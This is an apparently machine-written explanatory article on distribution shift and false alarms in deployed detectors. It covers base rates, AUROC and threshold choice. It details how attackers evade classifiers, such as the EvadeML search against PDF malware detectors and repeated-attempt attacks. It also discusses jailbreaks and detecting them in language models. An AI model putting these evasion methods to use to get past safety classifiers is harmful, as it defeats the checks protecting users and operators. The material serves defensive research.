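# Distribution shift caused by adversarial inputs, and false alarms in deployed classifiers

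## How a detector decides, and what distribution shift means

A detector is a program that labels each input malicious or harmless and raises an alarm when the label is malicious. Email providers use detectors to catch spam, antivirus companies use them to catch malware, and companies that offer large language models use them to catch requests that attempt misuse. Developers build most modern detectors with machine learning. They collect past inputs whose true labels they know, and a training procedure adjusts the detector until it labels most of them correctly. This works as long as future inputs resemble past ones. *Distribution shift* is the general term for when they don't. Detectors regularly face it because some of the people sending inputs are trying to get past them and will change what they send until they succeed.

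A detector can miss an attack, or it can flag a harmless input, which is called a false alarm. For example, a spam filter might catch a job offer, or a chatbot might refuse a chemistry student's homework question. Attackers who shift the data plainly make missed attacks more common, but their effect on false alarms is less direct because of how the error rates are defined.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

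A spam filter, for example, first turns a message into features, which are measured properties such as the words in the text and the number of links. It then combines the features into one number, the score. In the simplest filters, each word has a weight, positive if the word was common in past spam and negative if it was common in ordinary mail, and the score is the sum of the weights. A neural network's calculation is much more complicated, but it also produces a number. Finally, the filter compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the filter raises an alarm; otherwise it lets the message through.

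Training determines the scores, but whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but catches fewer attacks. The threshold in use, together with the error rates it gives, is the detector's operating point. To calculate those rates, let TP and FN be the numbers of malicious inputs that do and do not set off an alarm, and let FP and TN be the same counts for harmless inputs.

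| Quantity | Formula | Meaning | Usual name in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *D* | TP / (TP + FN) | fraction of malicious inputs that set off an alarm | true positive rate (TPR), recall |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | FP / (FP + TN) | fraction of harmless inputs that set off an alarm | false positive rate (FPR) |
| Base rate, *b* | (TP + FN) / all inputs | fraction of all inputs that are malicious | prevalence |
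| False-alarm share | FP / (FP + TP) | fraction of all alarms that are false | 1 − precision |

The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that the detector flags, so changes in the malicious inputs don't affect it as long as the detector and its threshold stay the same. The false-alarm share is the fraction of all alarms that are false, so it rises when attacks become rarer or harder to catch, even if the detector treats harmless inputs exactly as before.

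### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%, and it processes a million inputs, 1,000 of them malicious. It raises 9,990 false alarms (1% of the 999,000 harmless inputs) and 750 true alarms (75% of the malicious ones), so 93% of its 10,740 alarms are false.

Bayes' theorem gives the share directly:

$$\text{false-alarm share} = \frac{(1-b)\,F}{(1-b)\,F + b\,D}$$

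With *b* at 0.001, the weight on *F* is 999 times the weight on *D*, so a better detection rate barely lowers the false-alarm share. A detector that caught all 1,000 attacks would still have a false-alarm share of 91%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower the share to 57%, with 999 false alarms and 750 true ones.

Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs and network traffic. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two daily intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. The base rate of intrusion records is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,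 only about 2% would be real, and by that point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, who seemed to have lost faith in a warning device by the time half of its alarms were false.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 does not carry over to other systems, but the structure of his argument does. When attacks are rare, a detector's usefulness depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises attacks. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and judged that the fallacy was still in effect and that the field had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has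 to be.

Axelsson also reviewed an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which testers ran previously unknown attacks against several intrusion detectors. Detection rates fell sharply, without a matching rise in false-alarm rates. Axelsson conjectured that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the background traffic, though he could not get the data to check. If he was right about the traffic, the false-alarm rates could hardly have changed, because they are calculated only from harmless inputs. In that case, the test also gave little idea of how the detectors would handle new kinds of harmless traffic.

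### Ranking quality and the operating point

Many papers on detectors lead with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest setting to its lowest. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for coin-flipping. There is an equivalent reading that is easier to picture. Pair every malicious input with every harmless one, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the malicious input has the higher score. In the notation of *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), lightly adapted:

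$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_m\, n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_h}\mathbf{I}\big(s(x_i^{(m)}) > s(x_j^{(h)})\big)$$

Here $n_m$ and $n_h$ are the numbers of malicious and harmless inputs, *s* is the score, and **I** equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. The formula contains no threshold, and its expected value does not change with the proportion of attacks. It measures how well the detector ranks inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

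Very different detectors can therefore have the same AUROC. For example, detector A might score 98% of malicious inputs above every harmless one and the other 2% below all of them. Detector B might score every malicious input above 98% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 2%. Both have an AUROC of 0.98. On the million inputs of the worked case, A can catch 980 attacks with no false alarms, while B cannot catch any without raising 19,980 false alarms.

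Those two detectors are extreme cases, but more ordinary ones can also look far better by AUROC than they are in use. If the scores of harmless and malicious inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 75% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% has an AUROC of about 0.98. This is the same detector that produced 93% false alarms in the earlier example. Its operator could raise the threshold until half of the alarms were real, but the detector would then catch only about 345 of the 1,000 attacks. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) attributes the effect to the denominator of the false-alarm rate, which includes so many harmless inputs that thousands of false alarms barely move the ROC curve. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%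 of the million inputs.

Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a competition to find early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that a low false-alarm rate can still mean a prohibitive number of false alarms at the real frequency of disease. For a heart condition with roughly 471 negative cases to each positive one, *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) relies mainly on average precision, a measure that drops quickly when false alarms are among the highest-scoring cases. But average precision depends on the base rate, so figures from datasets with different base rates are not comparable. The useful figures for a deployed detector are its detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate and the base rate.

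### Distribution shift

Every one of these figures is an average over some population of inputs, and populations change. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its label, malicious or harmless. The training distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label in the training data, and the deployment distribution $p_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)$ gives the same for live use. Many learning methods assume that the two are equal. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption; it is what allows developers to treat a low error on past data as a sign of a low error later. Distribution shift, or "dataset shift" in much of the literature, is any case in which

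$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{deploy}}(x,y).$$

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) was the first book-length collection on the subject. It opens with the example of a spam filter that took a few years to develop, by which time the types of spam might have changed.

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$, and in each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed. Researchers long used the names for these shifts inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed common definitions, and more recent work such as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the terms in much the same way.

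In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels $p(y|x)$ stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Suppose a company trains its spam filter before its staff start to order supplies online. A year later, their mailboxes are full of order confirmations. These messages are as harmless as they would have been before, but the filter was trained on few examples like them, and a text full of prices and links may well get a high spam score. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues note that covariate shift is no problem for a model that has captured the true $p(y|x)$. A real detector only approximates it, and the approximation may be poor where training examples were few.

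*Prior shift*, or label shift, is a change in the class proportions $p(y)$ while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. Spam and ordinary mail each look as they did before, but there is more of one and less of the other. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used on mail that is one-tenth spam. At a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate stay the same, but the false-alarm share changes. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the detection rate 75%, as before, a thousand messages produce 5 false alarms and 375 true ones when half are spam, and 9 false alarms and 75 true ones when a tenth are. The false-alarm share rises from 1.3% to 10.7%, even though the filter is no worse at telling spam from ordinary mail.

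In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same message changes, so $p(y|x)$ differs while $p(x)$ stays the same. Suppose a shop sends weekly offers to people who never asked for them, and a filter learns to block the offers. Later the same people join the shop's loyalty scheme and want the offers. The emails have not changed, but every alarm on them is now false. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also apply the term to a change in $p(x|y)$ with $p(y)$ fixed, in problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Spam with new wording fits that version. Security researchers often use "concept drift" more loosely, for almost any change in attacks over time.

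A fixed detector's false-alarm rate can change only if the shift affects the harmless inputs, because the rate is the probability that an input drawn from $p(x\,|\,\text{harmless})$ scores above the threshold. The order confirmations changed that distribution by adding a new kind of harmless mail, and the loyalty scheme changed it by moving existing mail into the harmless class. New wording in spam does not change the distribution of harmless mail.

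Real shifts usually mix several kinds of change, especially when someone causes them on purpose. Moreno-Torres and colleagues single out spam filtering and intrusion detection as fields where an adversary distorts the live data and can introduce any kind of shift. At the time, they considered simultaneous changes in both factors impossible to solve. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes an adversary as picking a distribution that is exceptionally hard for the model in question, whereas a new camera degrades an image classifier by accident, without targeting its weaknesses.

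### Integrity and availability

Adversaries can have different aims in causing a shift, and Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by the security goal they violate. An *integrity* attack gets malicious inputs past the detector through missed detections, as when a virus author gets a virus through a filter. An *availability* attack makes the detector interfere with normal use, usually through false alarms. For example, a merchant might try to make an intrusion detector block the customers of a rival's web shop.

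Evasion is an integrity attack in which the attacker changes a malicious input so that it keeps its function but scores as harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, also classifies it this way. Its availability category is broader than false alarms and covers any deliberate disruption of other users' timely and reliable access to a system, including attacks on the system's energy use and response time.

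Barreno and colleagues distinguish attackers who send inputs to a trained detector from those who tamper with its training data, a practice now known as poisoning. Attackers can use either method to target integrity or availability. For example, a spammer who replaces telltale words with synonyms attacks the integrity of a trained filter. A spammer who pads spam with everyday words, hoping the filter will retrain on it and start to block everyday mail, attacks availability through the training data.

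Papers differ slightly in how they use the term "availability". Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, reserve it for attacks that raise both kinds of error until a malware detector is unfit for any prediction. They also study harmless programs that an attacker has altered so that the detector flags them. Such a program does no damage itself, but it can get legitimate software blocked and reduce users' trust in the antivirus product. That loss of trust can help an attacker who wants to get in. Axelsson recalled old advice that the time to try to get around an electronic burglar alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

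## How attackers move inputs away from the training data

A deployed detector receives a mixture of harmless and malicious inputs, and attackers control only the malicious ones. Write $h(x)$ for the distribution of harmless inputs, $m(x)$ for the distribution of malicious inputs, and *b* for the base rate, as before. The distribution of all inputs, and the probability that a particular input is malicious, are then

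$$p(x) = (1-b)\,h(x) + b\,m(x), \qquad p(\text{malicious}\,|\,x) = \frac{b\,m(x)}{(1-b)\,h(x) + b\,m(x)}$$

When attackers change their methods, they replace $m$ with a new distribution $m'$. The harmless distribution, $h$, stays the same, but $m$ appears in both formulas, so the overall input distribution changes and so does the probability that a given input is malicious.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 PDF files, 100 of them malicious, and its detector checks only whether a file contains fonts. Malicious PDFs often contain none, because they are made to exploit a bug in the PDF reader and have no text to show. Now suppose the attackers start adding fonts to all their files.

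| Files | Harmless | Malicious | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fonts, before | 9 | 95 | 91% |
| With fonts, before | 891 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Without fonts, after | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| With fonts, after | 891 | 100 | 10% |

A detector that flags files without fonts catches 95 attacks before the change and none after it. It flags the same nine harmless files both times.

Overall traffic changes much less than the probability that a given input is malicious. If one input in a thousand is malicious, attackers can change everything they send and still leave 99.9% of the traffic unchanged. An operator who monitors only overall traffic may well miss the change.

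### Covariate shift or concept shift

Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift depends on whether *x* represents the whole input or only part of it. A PDF that takes over the reader's computer is malicious no matter how many fonts it has. So if *x* is the whole file, $p(y|x)$ stays the same and only $p(x)$ changes, which is covariate shift.

Detectors, however, work from a limited set of features, *z*, and many different files share the same features. The probability of malice given the features is an average over those files:

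$$p(\text{malicious}\,|\,z) = \sum_{x\,:\,\text{features}(x)=z} p(\text{malicious}\,|\,x)\;p(x\,|\,z)$$

The attackers add fonts to harmful files, which puts them in a group that used to be almost entirely harmless. The share of harmful files in that group rises, although no individual file's label changes. In terms of the features, this is the type of concept shift where $p(z|y)$ changes and $p(y)$ does not.

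The difference matters to a developer who wants to repair the detector. If the features still separate the classes, examples of the new attacks may be enough. If they don't, there is a ceiling on what any detector using those features can achieve. Whatever its scores and threshold, its detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F* satisfy

$$D - F \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|\,m'(z) - h(z)\,\right|$$

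The right-hand side is 1 when harmless and malicious inputs never have the same feature values, and 0 when their features have identical distributions. In the font example, it falls from 0.94 to 0.01. Any one trick does less harm to detectors with thousands of features, but they are still subject to the upper bound, and only new features can raise it.

Sometimes even the full input does not determine the label. A novelist and a poisoner could send a chatbot the same question about poisons, and a classifier could not tell from the text which of them had sent it.

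### The EvadeML search

The font example simplifies a real attack. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) described a program, now known as EvadeML, that automatically disguises malicious PDFs. They tested it on two detectors, Hidost and an open-source reimplementation of PDFrate. PDFrate uses 1,000 decision trees, with features such as a file's size and number of fonts, and scores the file by the fraction of trees that classify it as malicious. Hidost, which its developers designed to resist evasion, checks which of 6,087 structural elements a file contains.

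The search starts from a malicious PDF that the detector catches. The program makes 48 copies and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces parts of each, taking spare parts from three PDFs that the detector considers especially harmless. It then opens every copy in a virtual machine running an old version of Adobe's reader, to test whether the copy still does harm. A copy passes if it tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original. The program also submits each copy to the detector and reads off the score. For PDFrate, whose threshold is 0.5, it ranks the copies by

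$$\text{fitness}(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \text{score}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ still does harm} \\ \text{lowest possible value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack keeps the copies with the highest fitness, replaces broken ones, and changes the survivors again, for up to 20 generations. It succeeds as soon as a harmful copy has positive fitness. The attacker needs to see the detector's scores and know roughly what kind of features it uses, but doesn't need access to the detector's training data or internal workings.

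For both detectors, EvadeML found a version of each of the 500 malicious files in the experiment that evaded detection. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost. In one case, inserting pages from a harmless document raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43. PDFrate associated a lack of fonts with malicious PDFs, but those PDFs lacked fonts only because their creators had been "too lazy to insert any text".

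Xu and colleagues used only 500 of the archive's 10,980 files, mainly because most of the others showed no network activity in the test environment. This probably doesn't overstate the attack's success much, since real attackers can build a test for their own malware. A more important assumption is that the attacker can try thousands of copies without the operator reacting. Xu and colleagues thought hiding the scores might make their search infeasible. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presented a search that uses only the detector's yes-or-no decisions. The search rates each copy by how many further changes it takes to flip the detector's decision and how many to stop the malware from working.

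Attackers may not need access to the detector they want to evade. Of the 500 files that EvadeML altered to evade Hidost, 388 also evaded PDFrate, but only two of those altered to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost. In a talk, *Classifiers Under Attack* (2016), Evans reported getting 179 of 380 malicious PDFs past Gmail's detector by adding a meaningless line to their scripts and padding the files to about seven megabytes.

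### Changing the object and changing its features

EvadeML changes actual files, but much of the theory of evasion deals with changes to feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a detector computes from its inputs. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, trace this approach to two early papers. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled an attacker who alters feature vectors until the existing detector accepts them, and then designed a detector to withstand that attacker. In 2005, Lowd and Meek stated the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a malicious vector *x*, a detector *g* and a cost *c* for each possible change, the attacker looks for

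$$\min_{x'}\; c(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') = \text{harmless}$$

This is convenient for proofs and fast algorithms, but the best $x'$ may not correspond to any working file. An attacker who edits files also often cannot change one feature without changing others. For example, when EvadeML inserted pages into a PDF, it changed the file's size and its counts of fonts, objects and data streams.

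A feature-vector model can also understate what attackers can do. Xu and colleagues criticised earlier studies for assuming that attackers could only add content, since deleting something might break the malware. Of the 2,859 disguises that EvadeML found against Hidost, 2,098 involved deletions. EvadeML also lowered PDFrate's count of JavaScript, the programming language that most of this malware depends on, because PDFrate was counting a keyword that Adobe's reader did not need to run the code.

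Tong and colleagues compared the two approaches by hardening Hidost and its predecessor against conventional feature-vector attacks. EvadeML still often evaded them. The model improved greatly once they identified *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack, and barred the simulated attacker from altering them. In the notation above, conserved features limit which distributions $m'$ attackers can produce, and so how close they can bring $m'$ to $h$. The distinction matters less for images, because the pixels are both the object and the classifier's input.

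### How adversarial shift differs from natural drift

Office staff who start ordering supplies online change the mail that a spam filter receives, but they would do so whatever filter the company used. Attackers respond to the particular detector that is in their way. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, express this in the quantity that they want a detector to minimise. Leaving out a standard penalty for complexity, it is

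$$\sum_{i\ \text{harmless}} \ell\big(g_\beta(x_i),\,\text{harmless}\big) \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \ell\big(g_\beta(\mathcal{O}(\beta, x_i)),\,\text{malicious}\big)$$

Here β stands for the detector's parameters, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong label, and $\mathcal{O}(\beta, x_i)$ is the input an attacker sends in place of $x_i$ after learning how the detector behaves. The harmless terms are the same as in ordinary training. In the malicious terms, β appears twice, so a developer who adjusts the detector also changes the attacks it will face. Xu and colleagues made the same point against a proposal to treat evasion as ordinary concept drift, noting that methods for handling drift assume the classifier itself does not cause the change.

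Attackers can therefore shift their inputs again after every update to the detector. When Li and colleagues simulated this contest on spam and handwritten digits, they typically had to refit the detector 5 to 20 times before the simulated attacker stopped finding new attacks. Real attackers can also invent methods that a simulation doesn't include.

Attackers also repeat whatever works. EvadeML saves successful sequences of edits and tries them on the next file, and a single edit, inserting one page, got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. Goodfellow (2019) observed in *A Research Agenda* that most research on attacks had studied attackers who change the distribution of inputs. He pointed out that attackers can also violate machine learning's usual assumption that inputs are independent of one another, by trying inputs until one gets through and then sending it repeatedly.

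His example is an image classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary images. An attacker who may submit 10,000 images needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake and can then repeat it 9,950 times. The error rate rises from 2% to about 99.5% without any altered images. To keep it down to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. With *r* as the ordinary error rate and *n* as the number of attempts, the error rate under attack is

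$$\tilde r = \frac{n - 1/r}{n}$$

which approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small *r* is. A low average error rate is therefore little protection for a detector that never changes.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker risks by failing. Goodfellow contrasted someone trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, who risks arrest with each attempt, with someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts, who risks almost nothing. The first attacker is much better off if he can buy the system and practise on his own copy.

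### Do adversarial inputs look unusual?

If disguised attacks were always statistically unusual, a developer could catch them without knowing how they worked. Researchers have disagreed about whether they are since at least 2017, mostly based on experiments with *adversarial examples*. These are typically images with pixel changes that people barely notice but that cause a classifier to give the wrong label.

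Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly. They used a test based on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between two sets of inputs. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the two sets together, split them at random and measured again. Often, 50 adversarial examples were enough to reveal a difference, both for Android malware and for images of handwritten digits.

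Their theoretical argument proves less than it seems to. A model's mistakes, taken together, have a different distribution from its inputs as a whole, but each mistake may be an ordinary input. In Goodfellow's example, the attacker sends an unaltered image, which would not look odd on its own, though a thousand copies of it would look very odd.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) also challenged the experimental evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeating ten detection methods, including those of Grosse and colleagues. With a stronger attack, the MMD test detected no difference even with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Another method looked for images whose representation inside the network was far from those of the training images, but 80% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images were more typical by this measure than the originals.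 One method did find a real difference in the handwritten digits, but only because the attack had left faint marks in the borders, which are almost always blank in that dataset. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their approach was vulnerable to such attacks, but noted that these take more computation.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, replied that earlier researchers had misapplied the test. Those researchers had used a crude, untuned measure of similarity to compare raw pixels, and had ignored that adversarial examples often depend on one another, for instance because an attacker makes several from the same photograph. Gao and colleagues corrected these problems, compared the network's internal representations instead of pixels, and could then tell natural and adversarial images apart.

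That result held for attackers who were not trying to fool the test. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, built an attack that minimises the MMD while changing the classifier's answer. Gao and colleagues' test had detected three standard attacks every time with 50 examples or fewer. The new attack still fooled the classifier 97% of the time, and with 300 examples the test raised an alarm in only 6% of trials, about the rate expected on harmless images. But with 2,000 examples, half of them used for tuning, the test detected the attack in 78% of trials.

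*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric reason why simple attacks tend to produce unnatural inputs. The paper examines the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For images of 3,072 numbers, this set had about 3,060 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class had only about 20. The "cat" set therefore includes a vast number of images that no person would call a cat, and some of them lie very close to any given photograph. An attacker who takes the nearest one will probably leave the thin region of natural images, often called the data manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks move inputs off this manifold in models that match images with text.

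Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, use two signs of this departure: the spread of the network's internal representations, and how those representations respond to random noise. Their test detected attacks almost every time from batches of only ten images, and they report that it also withstood an attack designed to evade it. But *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives reason for caution about relying on stability. It tested a detector that checks whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer when its input is slightly disturbed. Against attacks designed without regard to the detector, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. When the attack also aimed for stability, it fooled the classifier less often, but the AUROC fell as low as 0.05 because the adversarial images had become more stable than natural ones. A detector that also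 flagged excessive stability could have caught them, though an attacker who knew that could aim for an ordinary level of stability instead.

Attackers can have reasons to stay near natural data even when nobody is testing for unusual inputs. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) observes that unnatural changes often exploit quirks of one model and fail on others. Its attack suppresses such changes so that the images will also fool models the attacker cannot access.

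Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a model past its safety training, were easy to separate from ordinary prompts in the model's early layers. However, its prompts came from existing collections, and none were attacks that a program had optimised against a model. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting a type of jailbreak that dictates the start of the answer, but only 0.008 for a type that forbids the usual phrases of refusal. Jailbreaks of the second type almost always had lower perplexity than the harmless prompts.

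Statistical tests can often detect attacks that were not designed to evade them. Attackers who know about a test can usually remove most of the traces it detects, but their attacks then take more effort or succeed less often. Even a good test may be hard to use where attacks are rare. Zhou and colleagues tried batches in which at least a fifth of the images were adversarial, but if one input in a thousand were an attack, 99% of batches of ten would contain none. They also point out that their test detects differences from the reference data, so a harmless change in the inputs can set it off too.

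## How evasive attacks lead to more false alarms

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a harmless input scores above the threshold, *t*. With $s(x)$ for the score and $h(x)$ for the distribution of harmless inputs, as before,

$$F = \sum_x h(x)\,\mathbf{I}\big(s(x) > t\big)$$

where **I** is again 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. The formula has no term for malicious inputs. Attackers who disguise their malware or reword their prompts change $m$, the distribution of malicious inputs, and that leaves *F* exactly as it was.

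Operators can even set the threshold without looking at a single attack. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define it from the scores of a set *C* of harmless prompts:

$$t_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept, and a fraction 1 − α of the prompts score at or below $Q_{1-\alpha}$. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is just below the ten highest scores.

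So *F* can change only if the harmless inputs, the scores or the threshold change. Evasive attacks can still lead to more false alarms, mostly because people react to them. There are six routes:

- Disguised attacks set off fewer true alarms, so a larger share of all alarms are false, although the false-alarm rate stays the same.
- The operator lowers the threshold to win back detections.
- The developer updates the detector on new attacks, and it starts to treat features of harmless inputs as signs of attack.
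- Honest users have the same tools or habits as attackers.
- Attackers send harmless decoys that set off alarms.
- The operator relies on a detector of unusual inputs, which fires on any change, including harmless ones.

### Fewer true alarms

In the base-rate example, the detector checked a million inputs, 1,000 of them malicious, and raised 9,990 false alarms and 750 true ones. It flagged 1% of the harmless inputs and 75% of the malicious ones. A threshold of 2.326 gives these rates if harmless and malicious scores follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1.

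Now suppose attackers find a disguise that lowers their mean score to 1.5. If Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, the new detection rate is

$$D = 1 - \Phi(2.326 - 1.5) = 1 - \Phi(0.826) \approx 20\%$$

The detector catches only 204 attacks and still raises 9,990 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are false rises from 93% to 98%. Security staff who used to find one real attack in every 14 alarms now find one in every 50. They may well conclude that the detector is flagging more harmless inputs, even though total alarms have fallen by 5%.

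Analysts could slightly inflate the measured false-alarm rate by mistaking disguised attacks for harmless inputs and recording true alarms as false. But attacks are so rare here that mislabelling all 204 true alarms would raise the rate only from 1% to 1.02%, so these mistakes can't explain a large rise.

Industry figures on false alarms may measure the share of alerts that are false rather than the share of harmless inputs that are flagged. Raff, Filar and Holt (2020) report in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* that more than 20% of security alerts are false, and that the figure is half in some organisations. Such figures could rise because attacks are better disguised, but also because there are fewer attacks or the detector is worse.

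### Lowering the threshold

An operator who wants to catch 75% of attacks again can lower the threshold until three quarters of the disguised attacks score above it. That takes a threshold of 0.826, and the false-alarm rate becomes

$$F = 1 - \Phi(0.826) \approx 20\%$$

On a million inputs, this means about 204,000 false alarms, twenty times as many as before, to catch the same 750 attacks. (The figure matches the 20% detection rate above only because 1.5 is half of 3.) The operator could also settle for less:

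| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1.0% | 20% | 9,990 | 204 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 31% | 22,700 | 309 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 50% | 66,700 | 500 |
| 0.826 | 20.4% | 75% | 204,000 | 750 |

The first hundred or so extra attacks cost about 120 false alarms each, and the last 250 cost about 550 each.

An operator who weighs false alarms against missed attacks might not lower the threshold. Before the disguise, lowering it slightly would have caught one more attack for every 84 extra false alarms. Afterwards, lowering it slightly from the same threshold would bring 94 extra false alarms for each additional attack caught. An operator willing to accept at most 84 would now raise the threshold to about 2.40, and the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.8%. Lowering the threshold makes sense only for an operator who values detections more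 highly than before or who requires a minimum detection rate.

Companies that offer powerful AI models may insist on a safety margin, blocking some harmless requests so that fewer attacks get through, because a single missed attack could be very harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a margin for the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Because users sometimes trick the classifiers, Anthropic sets them to fire even on requests that it knows are probably harmless. An attacker whose disguise lowers the classifier's score only a little then still fails, or gets help only with something low-risk. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, but gave no false-alarm rates. A developer can create a margin by lowering the classifier's threshold or through the labels in its training data, and either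 way more of users' harmless requests are blocked.

Operators can broaden their safeguards before any attack occurs. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's other safeguards from users, and explained why in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. The company argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic has since made the safeguards visible and called the secrecy the wrong trade-off. But if its reasoning about probing was right, the prospect of evasion alone is enough to raise the false-alarm rate.

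Catching attacks causes the most false alarms when disguised attacks look almost the same as honest requests. The upper bound on *D* − *F* is then close to zero, so catching nearly every attack means blocking nearly everything. Biology is close to this case, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. At launch, the model's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, and Anthropic accepted the false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. But much of the overlap was avoidable. Two months later, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

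### Updating the detector

A developer can also respond to evasion by training the detector on the new attacks, which changes the scores. The office PDF detector that checked only for fonts is an extreme case. To catch the attackers' new files, it would have to flag every file with fonts, including 891 of the 900 harmless ones. Detectors that check more features are unlikely to fail this badly, but they can still learn to treat one harmless feature as a sign of attack.

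In a simple filter that adds up weights, a feature's weight depends on how much more common it is in malicious training inputs than in harmless ones:

$$w = \log\frac{p(\text{feature}\,|\,\text{malicious})}{p(\text{feature}\,|\,\text{harmless})}$$

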